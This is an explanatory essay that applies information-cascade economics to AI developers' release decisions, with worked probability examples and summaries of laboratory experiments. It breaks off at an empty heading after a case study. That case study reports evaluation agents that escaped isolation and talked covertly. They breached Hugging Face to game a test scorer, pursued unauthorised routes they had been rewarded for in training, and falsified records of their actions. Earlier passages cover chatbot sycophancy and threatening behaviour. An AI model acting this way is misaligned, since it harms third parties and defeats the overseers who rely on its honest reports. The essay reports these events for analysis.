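# Public disclosures that could break a cascade of AI releases

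## What a cascade of AI releases is

An information cascade is a run of decisions in which each decision-maker acts the same way regardless of its own private evidence. It can arise wherever people see what others chose before them but not what those others knew. Two papers brought the idea into economics. Banerjee (1992) called it herd behaviour in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, gave it the name that economists mostly use now.

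In Banerjee's example, a hundred people arrive one at a time to choose between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Each knows that the prior odds slightly favour A, 51 to 49, and has a private tip, which may be wrong. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person with the only tip for A arrives first and goes into A. The second person infers that the first had a tip for A. That cancels her own tip for B, so she follows the prior odds and goes into A too. She would have chosen A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All hundred eat at A, even though each reasons soundly and their pooled tips would have made it practically certain that B was better.

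The companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also decide one after another and can see each other's decisions. A release cascade would be an information cascade in which these developers set aside their own test results and release models because rivals' releases suggest that the risk is acceptable. That AI releases follow this pattern is a hypothesis. It is worth testing because, according to the same theory, a cascade is based on so little evidence that a small amount of public information can make decision-makers use their own evidence again.

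### Three developers

Suppose three developers have each finished a similar model and must decide in turn whether to release it. Nobody knows whether the risk is acceptable, and before any testing the odds are even. Each developer runs its own tests, which come out either reassuring or worrying and are right more often than not. Each can see whether the earlier developers released, but not their test results. This is the basic model of the 1992 cascades paper, applied to AI releases.

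The first developer has only its own test results to guide it, so it releases if they are reassuring and holds back if they are worrying. Anyone who sees its decision can infer which kind of results it got.

Suppose the first developer releases. The second developer now knows of one reassuring result. If its own tests are also reassuring, it releases too. If they are worrying, the two results cancel out and the odds are even again, so in the model it decides by tossing a coin.

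Suppose the second developer also releases, whether because of its tests or the coin flip. The third developer can be sure that the first had reassuring results. The second probably did too, because a release is more likely to follow reassuring tests than worrying tests and a coin flip that favoured release. If the third developer's own tests are worrying, it has one bad result to weigh against one good result and another that is probably good. The balance still favours release, so it releases despite its own evidence.

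The third developer would also have released on good results, so a fourth can infer nothing about the third's tests from its release. The fourth therefore faces the same decision and makes the same choice. Ten developers could follow, and the evidence behind all the releases would still be one reassuring result and one that was probably reassuring. In their later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues describe the tipping point using the "social belief". For AI, this is the public belief, meaning the probability that releasing is acceptable, judged only from what everyone can see. Once the public belief is more precise than a single private signal, the next developer stops using its own signal.

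The outcome depends heavily on the order of the test results. Two reassuring results followed by two worrying ones produce a row of releases, while the same four results in the opposite order produce a row of holds. If the developers had shared their results as well as their decisions, the evidence would have kept accumulating, and they would eventually have settled on the right answer. The survey also describes "fashion leaders", early movers whom the others believe to be slightly better informed and defer to at once. A developer known for careful testing could have this effect on its rivals, and their releases would then rest on that one company's tests.

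### What the parts of the model stand for

The private signal is evidence about risk that only one developer holds. Much of it comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as a cyberattack. Large developers publish safety frameworks that set out which capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds in each area. A model at the "High" threshold significantly amplifies existing routes to severe harm, and one at "Critical" creates a new kind of route. The company's evidence also includes its assessment of whether its safeguards work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version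 of the framework was coming.

What rivals see, in the simple version, is the release.

The unknown fact is whether the risk of releasing is acceptable, which fits the cascade model less closely. OpenAI's 2025 text commits the company not to deploy a model at the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The likelihood of such harm, given the safeguards, is a question of fact, and a rival's decision can be evidence about it, but how much risk is too much is a judgement. The basic cascade model doesn't include this judgement because it assumes everyone gains and loses by the same amounts. AI developers may well differ in how much risk they will tolerate, so a cautious developer should learn rather little from a release by a developer it considers reckless.

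### Learning, competing and agreeing

Similar releases can follow one another without a cascade. In *Why do firms imitate each other?*, Lieberman and Asaba (2006) grouped theories of business imitation by whether firms follow others that seem to know more or follow rivals to keep up with them. Firms may also act alike without imitating anyone.

A developer responding to competition releases its system because it would otherwise lose customers or standing to a rival that has released. Its belief about the risk needn't change, but it now has more to lose by holding back alone. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that it does not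 meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. This is easy to mistake for learning, because a rival's release can change OpenAI's decision. But the policy assumes that the rival's system is dangerous, whereas in a cascade developers take the rival's release as evidence that the danger is small.

Independent agreement is harder to spot. Every developer may have run its own tests and found them reassuring, or all of them may have reacted to the same outside event. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) examines the AI risks that companies disclose in their filings and gives an example of firms reacting to a common event. Microsoft disclosed five types of risk in 2018. If other firms had learned from it, those disclosures should have spread gradually, yet before 2023 none of the five had reached more than 5% of the firms in the sample. Firms then took up risk types together after OpenAI released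 ChatGPT. Someone who began watching in 2023 could easily have mistaken this for copying. The study concerns disclosures, not product releases, but someone could make the same mistake about releases.

Asaba and Lieberman (1999), in *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?*, tested whether an outsider can tell these explanations apart. They studied Japanese soft drinks, an industry in which 28 firms brought out honey drinks in 1989, a few years after the beverage company Suntory had made them popular. They reasoned that firms that learn from others should follow larger companies, whose moves carry better information, while firms that compete should match their direct rivals, meaning companies of similar size or from the same original industry. They found that firms entering a brand-new category followed larger competitors, while firms in established categories tended to match similar ones. If the result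 carries over to AI, learning should matter most when a kind of model is new. The test itself would work poorly for AI, because the few leading developers are both each other's closest rivals and best-informed examples, so both theories predict that they will follow the same companies.

Companies may learn more from a rival's failures than from its successes. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) studied how drug developers decide whether to continue a project after a competitor's fails, using the timing of failures to examine learning and competition together. A competitor's failure is discouraging evidence about a shared technology, but it also leaves an opening in the market. The disclosure of a dangerous fault in one AI company's model could likewise both discourage and encourage its rivals.

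What a disclosure can be expected to do depends on whether the releases are a cascade or a commercial race. Bikhchandani and colleagues pointed out in 1992 that conformity becomes harder to break with each new adopter when people conform to avoid punishment, to gain the advantages of doing what others do, or simply because they prefer to conform. A cascade does not strengthen in this way, because later adopters add no information. Public evidence that would easily break a cascade might therefore hardly affect a commercial race.

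### Reopening and reversing

In the 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues count a cascade as broken when the next decision-maker's action depends on its own signal again. Breaking a cascade in this sense, which could more plainly be called reopening it, does not require the releases to stop.

The fourth developer was about to release regardless of its test results. Suppose that before it decides, a public warning arrives that is about as informative as one developer's tests. The warning offsets most of what the earlier releases had conveyed, so the developer now releases if its own results are reassuring and holds back if they are worrying. The fifth developer can learn something from either decision. A much stronger warning would reverse the cascade, and the fourth developer would hold back even with reassuring tests. Later decisions to hold back would then be as uninformative as the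 releases in the original cascade.

A release soon after a disclosure is poor evidence that the disclosure failed. The developer may have ignored the disclosure, or may have gone back to its own results and found them good.

A disclosure can break a cascade only if it is a public signal, meaning evidence that all developers see and know the others see. Four kinds of disclosure might qualify. The first is a serious incident, meaning harm or a loss of control that has already occurred with a system in use or under test. The second is a dangerous-capability result published by a developer or outside tester, which gives every rival a finding that might have stayed private. The third is a public warning from current or former staff about what a company knows or how it handles what it knows. The fourth is a government warning, sometimes based on tests or intelligence that no developer has seen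 in full.

### Where the analogy strains

Bikhchandani and colleagues chose their examples in 1992 by asking, among other things, whether people act in sequence, combine private information with what predecessors did, observe actions rather than conversation, and are free of outside pressure to conform. AI releases come in sequence. The hypothesis is that developers weigh rivals' choices against their own evidence. The last condition clearly fails, because developers have money and position at stake in matching each other.

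The number of leading AI developers is also small. The restaurant story is striking because 99 tips are ignored. With only a handful of developers, a cascade that begins at the third decision wastes few private signals, though each is a large share of all the evidence.

In the basic cascade model, everyone decides once and nobody learns how earlier choices turned out until it is too late to matter, but AI developers decide repeatedly and watch what happens to released systems. Months of wide use without a disaster are public evidence of safety. A developer that relies on that record is learning from outcomes, which is sounder than inferring safety only from a rival's decision to release.

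Each decision also concerns a new model. A rival's release is evidence about a developer's own model only to the extent that the two share capabilities and safeguards. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in the survey that when the right answer can change from one period to the next, cascades still form but are temporary, because earlier choices become less informative and eventually someone relies on private evidence again. Large jumps in capability should therefore break a release cascade even without a disclosure, unless developers assume that the new model is much like the last.

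A developer can also offer a restricted release to selected users, instead of releasing to the public or holding the model back. More options usually make decisions more informative, but the survey describes an exception. When signals are right 70% of the time and the penalty grows with the square of the error, adding a single middle option leads the first decision-maker to choose it whatever its signal, and everyone else follows. A restricted release could become this kind of safe middle choice, and rivals would then learn nothing from it about the tests behind it.

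Some test results are also public. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Law now shapes some of this openness. OpenAI also publishes a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Full disclosure has drawbacks, however. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned that some results are hazardous to share, and that competitors might learn from them that they are falling behind and cut back on safety to catch up. Rivals therefore see more than each other's release decisions but less than the full test results, which makes a cascade less likely than in the basic model.

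Unlike releases, holds can be invisible. In the model, a hold is as visible as a release, and a single visible hold can keep a cascade from forming. In practice, a developer may not know that a rival has a comparable model. In its report on the staged release of the language model GPT-2, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI recalled having been unsure whether and how quickly other laboratories would build something similar. The problem may grow. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them for internal use, while only a fifth expected public deployment. If releases are visible and many holds are not, a developer that counts only the decisions it can see will be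 more reassured than it should be.

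## How one public signal can break a cascade

In the 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues formally define a cascade as fragile if showing everyone one more signal, of the kind each decision-maker holds privately, would have some chance of breaking it. By this definition, every cascade in the basic model is fragile, however many people join it.

The definition requires only "some chance" because the extra signal might support the cascade. If someone published one more developer's test results during a series of releases, and the results were reassuring, the releases would continue.

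### A worked example

Suppose that before any testing, the risk of releasing is equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable, and that each developer's tests are right 70% of the time. A worrying result then has a 70% chance of appearing if the risk is unacceptable and a 30% chance if it is acceptable. The ratio of these two chances, 7/3 or about 2.3, is the result's likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the evidence is. A worrying result divides the odds that the risk is acceptable by 7/3, and a reassuring result multiplies them by 7/3.

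In the earlier story of three developers, a developer whose evidence was evenly balanced tossed a coin. To keep the numbers simple, such a developer now follows its own tests.

The first two developers release. Under this rule, both must have had reassuring tests, since the second would have held back if its tests were worrying. The odds that the risk is acceptable are therefore 7/3 times 7/3, or 49 to 9, which makes the public belief 0.845. A third developer with worrying tests still puts the probability at 0.70 and releases. Every later developer would also release with worrying tests, so the public belief stays at 0.845 however many releases follow.

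A public warning that is also right 70% of the time, such as a result published by an outside tester, then lowers the public belief to 0.70. A developer with reassuring tests would now have a belief of 0.845 and release, while one with worrying tests would have a belief of 0.50 and hold back. The warning has broken the cascade because developers' decisions depend on their own tests again.

The next developer is still more likely to release than to hold back. With the public belief at 0.70, its tests have a 58% chance of being reassuring (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Its release would bring the public belief back to 0.845 and restart the cascade, and an outsider would think the warning had done nothing. In the other 42% of cases, the developer holds back, the public belief drops to 0.50, and the developer after it relies only on its own tests.

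If no further public evidence arrives, there is a 79% chance that the developers settle back into releasing and a 21% chance that they settle into holding back. The effect is stronger than it sounds, because much of the 79% comes from cases in which the risk is acceptable and releasing is right. If the risk is unacceptable, the chance that they return to releasing is 41%, compared with 100% without the warning.

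Reversing the cascade takes much stronger evidence. For the next developer to hold back despite reassuring tests, the warning must outweigh three reassuring results: the two behind the cascade and the developer's own. That requires a likelihood ratio above 12.7, meaning the warning is right more than 92.7% of the time. Four independent warnings, each 70% accurate, would also be enough, but four newspaper reports of the same leak would count as only one warning.

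Public reassurance makes a cascade harder to break. If the outside tester had published a reassuring result after the second release, the public belief would have risen to 0.927, and it would have taken two 70% warnings instead of one to reopen the question.

These thresholds depend on the model's details. In the version with a coin toss, which Bikhchandani and colleagues used in 1992, a public signal weaker than one private signal can break a cascade, because the second release may have come from the toss. If private signals are right 70% of the time, a public warning would need to be right only about 57% of the time. The example also leaves out what a developer loses by holding alone, which would raise the threshold.

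Real warnings have no stated accuracy rate, so judging their strength means estimating how often they would occur if the risk were acceptable as well as if it were unacceptable. It is easy to consider only the second. Suppose a company's staff would go public 90% of the time if the risk were unacceptable, but also 60% of the time if it were acceptable, because they have other quarrels with management. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5, which is too low to reopen the cascade in the worked example.

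### When the answer may have changed

A cascade can also break without any new evidence, if people suspect that the facts have changed. In the survey's example, a hundred people have all made the same choice. Just before the 101st decides, there is a 10% chance that the right answer is redrawn at random. Half of such draws would give the old answer again, so the chance that the answer has changed is only 5%. Bikhchandani and colleagues find that this possibility is enough to make the 101st person follow their own signal. Eventually a new cascade forms, and the chance that it goes the opposite way from the old one is a little over 9.35%. Behaviour therefore changes nearly twice as often as the right answer does, and they call these swings fads.

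A 10% chance of a fresh draw is just enough if private signals are right 90% of the time and people toss a coin when undecided. In the worked example, developers' tests are right only 70% of the time, so the chance would have to reach 42% before the public belief fell to 0.70 and developers went back to their own results.

For AI, a fresh draw means that what developers inferred from earlier releases does not apply to the new model at all. A 42% chance of that seems far too high for a minor update, though perhaps not for a model that can do a new kind of dangerous task. But the survey's example may not be the right comparison, since a fresh draw is as likely to turn an unacceptable risk into an acceptable one as the reverse. If safeguards stay the same while capabilities grow, the risk should mostly change from acceptable to unacceptable. If that is the only possible change, the cascade reopens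 once developers see about a 17% chance of it.

A disclosure could also break a cascade by giving evidence that the newest models differ in some important way from their predecessors. The earlier releases would then be a poorer guide, even if the disclosure didn't show that they were mistakes, and developers would have more reason to look at their own tests.

### Early disclosures and repeated ones

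Publishing a signal too early can make developers less likely to settle on the right choice. In the worked example without any public signal, they eventually do so 84.5% of the time. Now suppose that, before the first developer decides, someone publishes a report that is right 75% of the time. The first developer trusts the report more than its own tests, so it does whatever the report recommends. The second developer learns nothing from the first one's choice and also follows the report. Every developer ends up relying on the report alone, so they are right only 75% of the time.

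So an early report can leave most developers worse off even if it is more accurate than any single developer's tests. In the example, this happens with any report between 70% and 84.5% accurate. A more accurate report helps. Bikhchandani and colleagues call the general pattern the principle of countervailing adjustment. When people start with better information, they stop using their own signals sooner, and those who come later lose the benefit of those signals.

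An early all-clear could cause harm by starting a series of releases, and an early alarm could do so by keeping a harmless system off the market. In 1992 Bikhchandani and colleagues gave the example of oat bran, which became popular after early medical reports that it lowered cholesterol. A later study contradicted the reports and ended the fad, and then another study suggested that oat bran was moderately effective after all.

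This problem disappears once a cascade has begun. Nobody is adding private information any more, so a public disclosure cannot discourage anyone from doing so, and in the 1992 model everyone then welcomes one. AI developers may often be in both situations at once. A published test of a new model can come late in a series of similar releases and still be the first public evidence about the next generation.

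A single disclosure offers no lasting protection, because another wrong cascade can form after the first one breaks. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed in 1992 that people eventually settle on the right choice if there is always some chance of new, independent public information before the next decision. They also calculated that, with private signals that are right 75% of the time and no public information, the correct cascade is under way by the thousandth person with a probability of 0.81. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises this to 0.86, and an average of ten raises it to 0.98.

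New information can also come from people who don't follow the crowd. In *How fragile are information cascades?*, Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2018) studied a model in which some people, called revealers, ignore everyone else and act only on their own signal. Nobody can tell who the revealers are. But in a wrong cascade, most revealers hold signals that point against the crowd, so dissent is more common than it would be if the crowd were right. The others can gradually work out whether the crowd is right from how often people dissent.

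Revealers must keep appearing for this to work, because a finite number leaves some fixed chance of ending in a wrong cascade. But each revealer ignores useful evidence and sometimes errs as a result, so having too many is also harmful. Peres and colleagues proved that the best balance in the long run is for a person's chance of being a revealer to shrink in proportion to one over their place in the queue, and that the chance of error then shrinks at the same rate.

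That formula doesn't apply directly to AI. With signals that are 70% accurate, roughly the first two dozen people would all have to be revealers, and there are fewer leading developers than that. But the general point is still relevant, because one developer that always acted on its own tests would keep giving its rivals evidence. Rivals would have to be able to see when it held back a release, though, and many such holds are not visible.

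### Counting the same evidence many times

We have assumed so far that the developers know most of their rivals' releases carried no new information, but they might not. *Fragility of information cascades* (Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues, 2010) describes a theory of "naïve herding" by the economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin, in which people believe that each earlier choice reflects only the chooser's private information. A developer that reasons this way treats ten releases as ten separate sets of reassuring tests.

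In the worked example, the error makes no difference after two releases, because those releases did reflect two reassuring results. Each further release increases the error, multiplying by 7/3 both the naive developer's odds and the strength of the warning needed to make that developer reconsider.

| Releases so far | Public belief, correctly inferred | Likelihood ratio needed to reopen | Public belief, naively inferred | Likelihood ratio needed to reopen |
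|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.845 | 2.3 | 0.845 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.845 | 2.3 | 0.927 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 0.845 | 2.3 | 0.986 | 30 |
| 10 | 0.845 | 2.3 | 0.9998 | 2,050 |

A likelihood ratio of 2,050 corresponds to a warning that is right about 99.95% of the time. Few public warnings could be that reliable. If developers think this way, the prediction that cascades are fragile holds only for the shortest runs, even though the evidence behind a long run is as weak as before.

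Counting every release separately is a mistake only if the later developers were copying. If all ten developers had acted on their own independent tests, their releases would be ten pieces of evidence, and a modest warning should not change anyone's mind. AI could fall between these two cases, because developers may run their own tests but use similar methods or the same outside testers. Their results would then share some errors, and ten releases would be weaker evidence than ten independent tests.

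### Strong test results and finer choices

There may be no cascade to break. In the worked example, all test results are equally strong, and none is strong enough to outweigh two earlier releases. A developer that found a worrying result with a likelihood ratio above 5.4 would hold back even after a long run of releases. The survey gives the general result that if private signals can be arbitrarily strong, nobody ever ignores their own signal completely and people eventually learn the truth.

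However, it can take them a very long time. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that an observer may be unable to distinguish extremely slow learning from a cascade in which learning has stopped. They add that no one can tell from data whether extremely strong signals are very rare or do not exist. Theorists can therefore assume either, and they choose largely for convenience.

Tests of AI models can probably provide stronger evidence of danger than of safety. A test in which a model carries out a dangerous task can be very convincing, whereas a test that finds nothing may have missed something. If so, a mistaken series of releases should end when some developer gets an alarming enough result, but a mistaken series of decisions not to release could last indefinitely, because no reassuring result would be strong enough to end it.

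A public warning can send developers back to their own test results only if they have kept testing. According to the survey, if private signals cost even a little to obtain, people eventually stop obtaining them because they plan to follow the others anyway. In the model, a developer that intended to release regardless would have little reason to pay for thorough tests. If a public warning then reopened the question, the developer would have no results of its own and would have to start testing.

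Finely graded choices can also prevent cascades. If people can adjust their actions by any amount, then under reasonable assumptions small differences in private evidence produce small differences in what they do, and others can infer the evidence from those actions. AI developers can make such choices about how many users get access, how strict the safeguards are and how long to wait. Rivals who paid attention to these details would learn more than they could from knowing only that a model was released.

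A few options are not enough, though. The survey measures the typical error in people's eventual choice, on a scale where the two possible truths are one unit apart. With signals that are right 70% of the time, going from three options to five cuts this error from 0.5 to less than 0.2. With signals that are right only 51% of the time, going from three options to 49 makes no difference, because nearly everyone still starts at or near the middle. If AI safety tests are weak evidence, varied release terms may not help much.

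### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested most of this with coloured or marked balls. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt set the pattern in 1997, in an experiment that Ziegelmeyer and colleagues summarise. Six participants had to guess which of two equally likely urns the experimenter had picked. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held the reverse, so a single ball indicated the right urn two times in three. Participants guessed in turn, each after seeing one ball privately and learning all the earlier guesses, and earned $2 if they were right.

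Cascades did form. When the theory implied that participants should follow the earlier guesses over the evidence of their own ball, they did so 70% of the time. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues calculated that the rate was 64% after two identical guesses and 80% after five. The theory predicts the same rate in both cases, because the later guesses add no information.

Anderson and Holt also ran a version in which everyone saw one or two extra balls after the fourth guess. Of the experiments described here, this is the closest to a public disclosure. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found 13 situations in which a participant had several balls that contradicted an established run of guesses, and the cascade collapsed in five of them. Thirteen is too few to estimate a rate, but the result doesn't suggest that cascades collapse easily.

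Participants departed from the theory more often in a third version, where the two urns were much more alike and one type of ball was much stronger evidence than the other. This matters for AI releases because worrying and reassuring results are unlikely to be equally informative.

Willinger and Ziegelmeyer (1998), in *Are more informed agents able to shatter information cascade in the lab?*, examined a different source of disruption, a better-informed person who arrives once the cascade is under way. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2010) studied the same question with 96 students at the University of Strasbourg. In each session, nine students formed a "low line" and guessed in turn after seeing all the earlier guesses. Each also had a ball that indicated the right answer two times in three. Seven others formed a "high line". They saw the low line's guesses, but their own balls were right four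 times in five, and nobody else saw their guesses. Each session had 15 rounds. A correct guess earned 10 French francs and a wrong one cost 5.

A ball that is right four times in five is as strong evidence as two ordinary balls that agree. A high-line student whose ball contradicted the crowd was therefore in much the same position as a developer that has worrying test results and has just seen an equally strong public warning. According to the theory, such a student should always break the cascade, however long it is.

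The students had 107 chances to break a cascade and took about a third of them. The rate varied between 20% and 53% across the six sessions. They broke at least half of the cascades when the guesses on one side outnumbered those on the other by three or fewer, but 15% after five or more identical guesses.

In half of the sessions, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also paid students to state how likely they thought each answer was. The students' beliefs kept rising with each additional guess after a cascade had started, whereas they would have stopped rising if the students had reasoned as the theory assumes. The beliefs closely matched what they would have been if everyone had followed their own ball, which is the pattern naive inference predicts. The students meant what they reported, since about 97% of their guesses agreed with their stated beliefs.

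But the students may have had good reason to trust a long run, because the people ahead of them ignored their own evidence less readily than the theory assumes. After a single guess that should have started a cascade in theory, only 24% of low-line students with a contrary ball followed it, so the next few guesses still carried information. High-line students gained from respecting the crowd in the sense that they guessed correctly 78.25% of the time, compared with the 76.19% they would have achieved by following the theory.

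The gain came entirely from rounds in which the students' own ball was misleading. When the ball was right, the students would have made 11% more correct guesses by following the theory. Their deference to the crowd hurt them in these rounds, which resemble a case where a true warning contradicts a mistaken crowd.

Other experiments show people trusting themselves too much. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues report that Dorothea Kübler and Georg Weizsäcker repeated the basic design in 2004 but charged a small price for looking at a ball. In theory, only the first participant should have paid, and everyone else should have copied the first guess. Participants paid to look more often than that, although most still followed the majority once it was large. The best statistical explanation was that they reasoned only a few steps ahead and thought others more error-prone than themselves. If developers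 behave like this, they will keep testing long after a strict cascade would make it pointless, and they will have results to go back to when a public warning comes.

Weizsäcker's 2010 meta-analysis pooled data from 13 experiments with the same basic model. It found that when participants would have done better to go against their own ball, given how people had actually behaved, they did so less than half the time.

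Cascades also break without a public signal if the sequence of guesses is long enough. Jacob Goeree and colleagues ran sequences of 20 and 40 guesses in 2007, and Ziegelmeyer and colleagues report that unbroken cascades were rare in them. Someone whose ball pointed the other way almost always guessed against the run eventually, and when the run had been wrong, the next one was usually right. Longer runs were also harder to break. When each ball had a two-in-three chance of pointing to the right answer, the chance of a collapse after a dozen identical guesses was under 10%.

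Together, the experiments suggest that people do not break cascades as easily as the theory predicts, unless only a few people have made the same choice. Early on, they rely on their own evidence more than they should, so a cascade often fails to form or collapses by itself. Once many others have made the same choice, they rely on the crowd more than they should under the theory, and even strong contrary evidence usually fails to move them.

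Whether a run of AI releases is short or long depends on what developers count. If they count each company once, the run is short, because there are only a few leading companies. If they count every new model as another reassurance, the run is long, and a disclosure would work best early, before the record had grown long enough to seem conclusive.

Most of these participants were students playing for small sums. *Information Cascades* (Alevy, Haigh and List, 2006) reports a cascade experiment with professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues note that it compared the professionals with college students, and they count it among the evidence that cascades are real. So the effect is not confined to beginners. An AI company still differs greatly from both groups, because its staff discuss their decisions before making them, don't know how reliable their tests are,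 and aren't told the right answer afterwards.

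## Disclosures of serious incidents

A developer chooses the conditions of a safety test and can keep the result to itself. It has less control over a serious incident, which happens under unplanned conditions and can harm outsiders who then report it. An incident also tests the people and systems around the model. A dangerous-capability evaluation might show that a model can break into computer systems, but not whether staff would notice and stop it in time, or whether a contractor had left a network connection open.

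After a developer discloses a serious incident, its rivals have to work out whether the cause also applies to them. Their own models may have the same fault if the cause was a training method that every developer uses. But if the developer's staff ignored an alarm, rivals whose staff respond to alarms more reliably could reasonably go ahead with their releases.

The effect of an incident depends on how careless rivals think the company is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is unacceptable only if all the leading models share a hidden fault, which would give each developer a 30% chance of a serious incident in a year. Each developer also has a 10% chance of an incident through its own carelessness, whether or not the fault exists. A company's total chance of an incident is then 37% if the fault exists and 10% if it doesn't, so an incident there has a likelihood ratio of 3.7. That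 would reopen the cascade in the earlier worked example, which needed a ratio of 2.3. If rivals think the company is careless enough to have a 30% chance of an incident even without the fault, the ratio drops to 1.7 (51% against 30%) and the cascade continues. A second incident at an equally careless company would raise the combined ratio to 2.9 and reopen the cascade, but only if the two incidents had separate causes.

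The company's own explanation warrants some caution because the company has an interest in what people conclude. It can benefit from citing a narrow cause, which suggests that it has already fixed the problem, or an industry-wide cause, which spreads the blame.

A developer that reads how another company's safeguards failed can also search its own records for the same failure and gain new private evidence. The basic cascade model leaves this out, because each decision-maker in it has one signal and already knows what it is.

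### Three earlier cases

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a limited group of users in February 2023. Within days, users published long conversations in which it threatened them or, in one case, told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said the chatbot could start giving inappropriate responses in sessions of 15 or more questions. It limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 a day, and began relaxing the limits within a week. Bing ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, so the conversations were direct evidence about a model OpenAI released the next month.

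In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, after a few days because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also disclosed that some of its expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that it had launched the update anyway because its other tests and a trial with users looked good. It promised to block future launches over such problems even when the measurements were favourable. The testers' concerns were a private signal, which OpenAI overrode because of its own reassuring data rather than a rival's release.

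In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on the social network X. xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok's text replies. It then apologised and blamed an update to the code around the chatbot, not the underlying language model. It said the update, which was active for 16 hours, had made Grok echo extremist posts by users. xAI removed the code and published Grok's revised instructions. A rival that accepted xAI's explanation would have learned almost nothing about its own models.

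### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was until OpenAI came forward five days later. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that several models were involved, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released.

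OpenAI gave a fuller account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company explained that it had been testing how well its models could attack software, without all the safeguards it applies to released products. It had intended the agents, which were separate runs of the models, to work offline and in isolation from each other. They found ways to communicate and to reach the internet, and they broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on the test. They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, citing OpenAI's technical report, that the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and read 956 stored secrets belonging to OpenAI.

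Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, which the test's designers had not intended. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined it anyway. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it assessed.

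OpenAI had private warnings well before the breach. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission. Axios reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI later wrote that some of these signs should have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July had not known how significant the agents' communication was. In the cascade model, a developer either uses its private signal or ignores it, but in a real company one team can have the signal while the people who need it don't know about it.

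Some of the causes were OpenAI's own. Its staff failed to pass on what they knew. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but was not running it on these evaluations. OpenAI calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. A rival that ran such monitoring could fairly discount this part of the evidence.

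Other causes of the incident could easily exist at other developers. OpenAI found that during training, models had sometimes received rewards for completing tasks by unauthorised means, and that this behaviour had become more common as a result. Rivals also train models by rewarding success. The impossible tasks came from ExploitGym, a test described in a published paper, and any developer that uses the same version gives its agents the same tasks. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, and predicted that many other companies' models would soon be as capable. The findings about training support this prediction, although it also suits OpenAI by spreading responsibility to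 other companies.

It is less clear what the breach implies about releases. The model mainly responsible was for internal research, was not planned for release, and was running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in normal use, and found that they could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A rival could accept that its own models might behave as OpenAI's did and still conclude that its released products were safe enough. But that conclusion would depend on OpenAI's own measurements of its safeguards, and on the rival's safeguards being equally good.

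METR's investigation gives rivals limited independent confirmation. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. METR said that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text notes it. METR did not check OpenAI's own report or planned remedies, and it acknowledged that while editing it had considered the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in. The findings are damaging enough to make a whitewash unlikely, but rivals should still treat the two reports as only partly independent evidence.

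### What the other developers found

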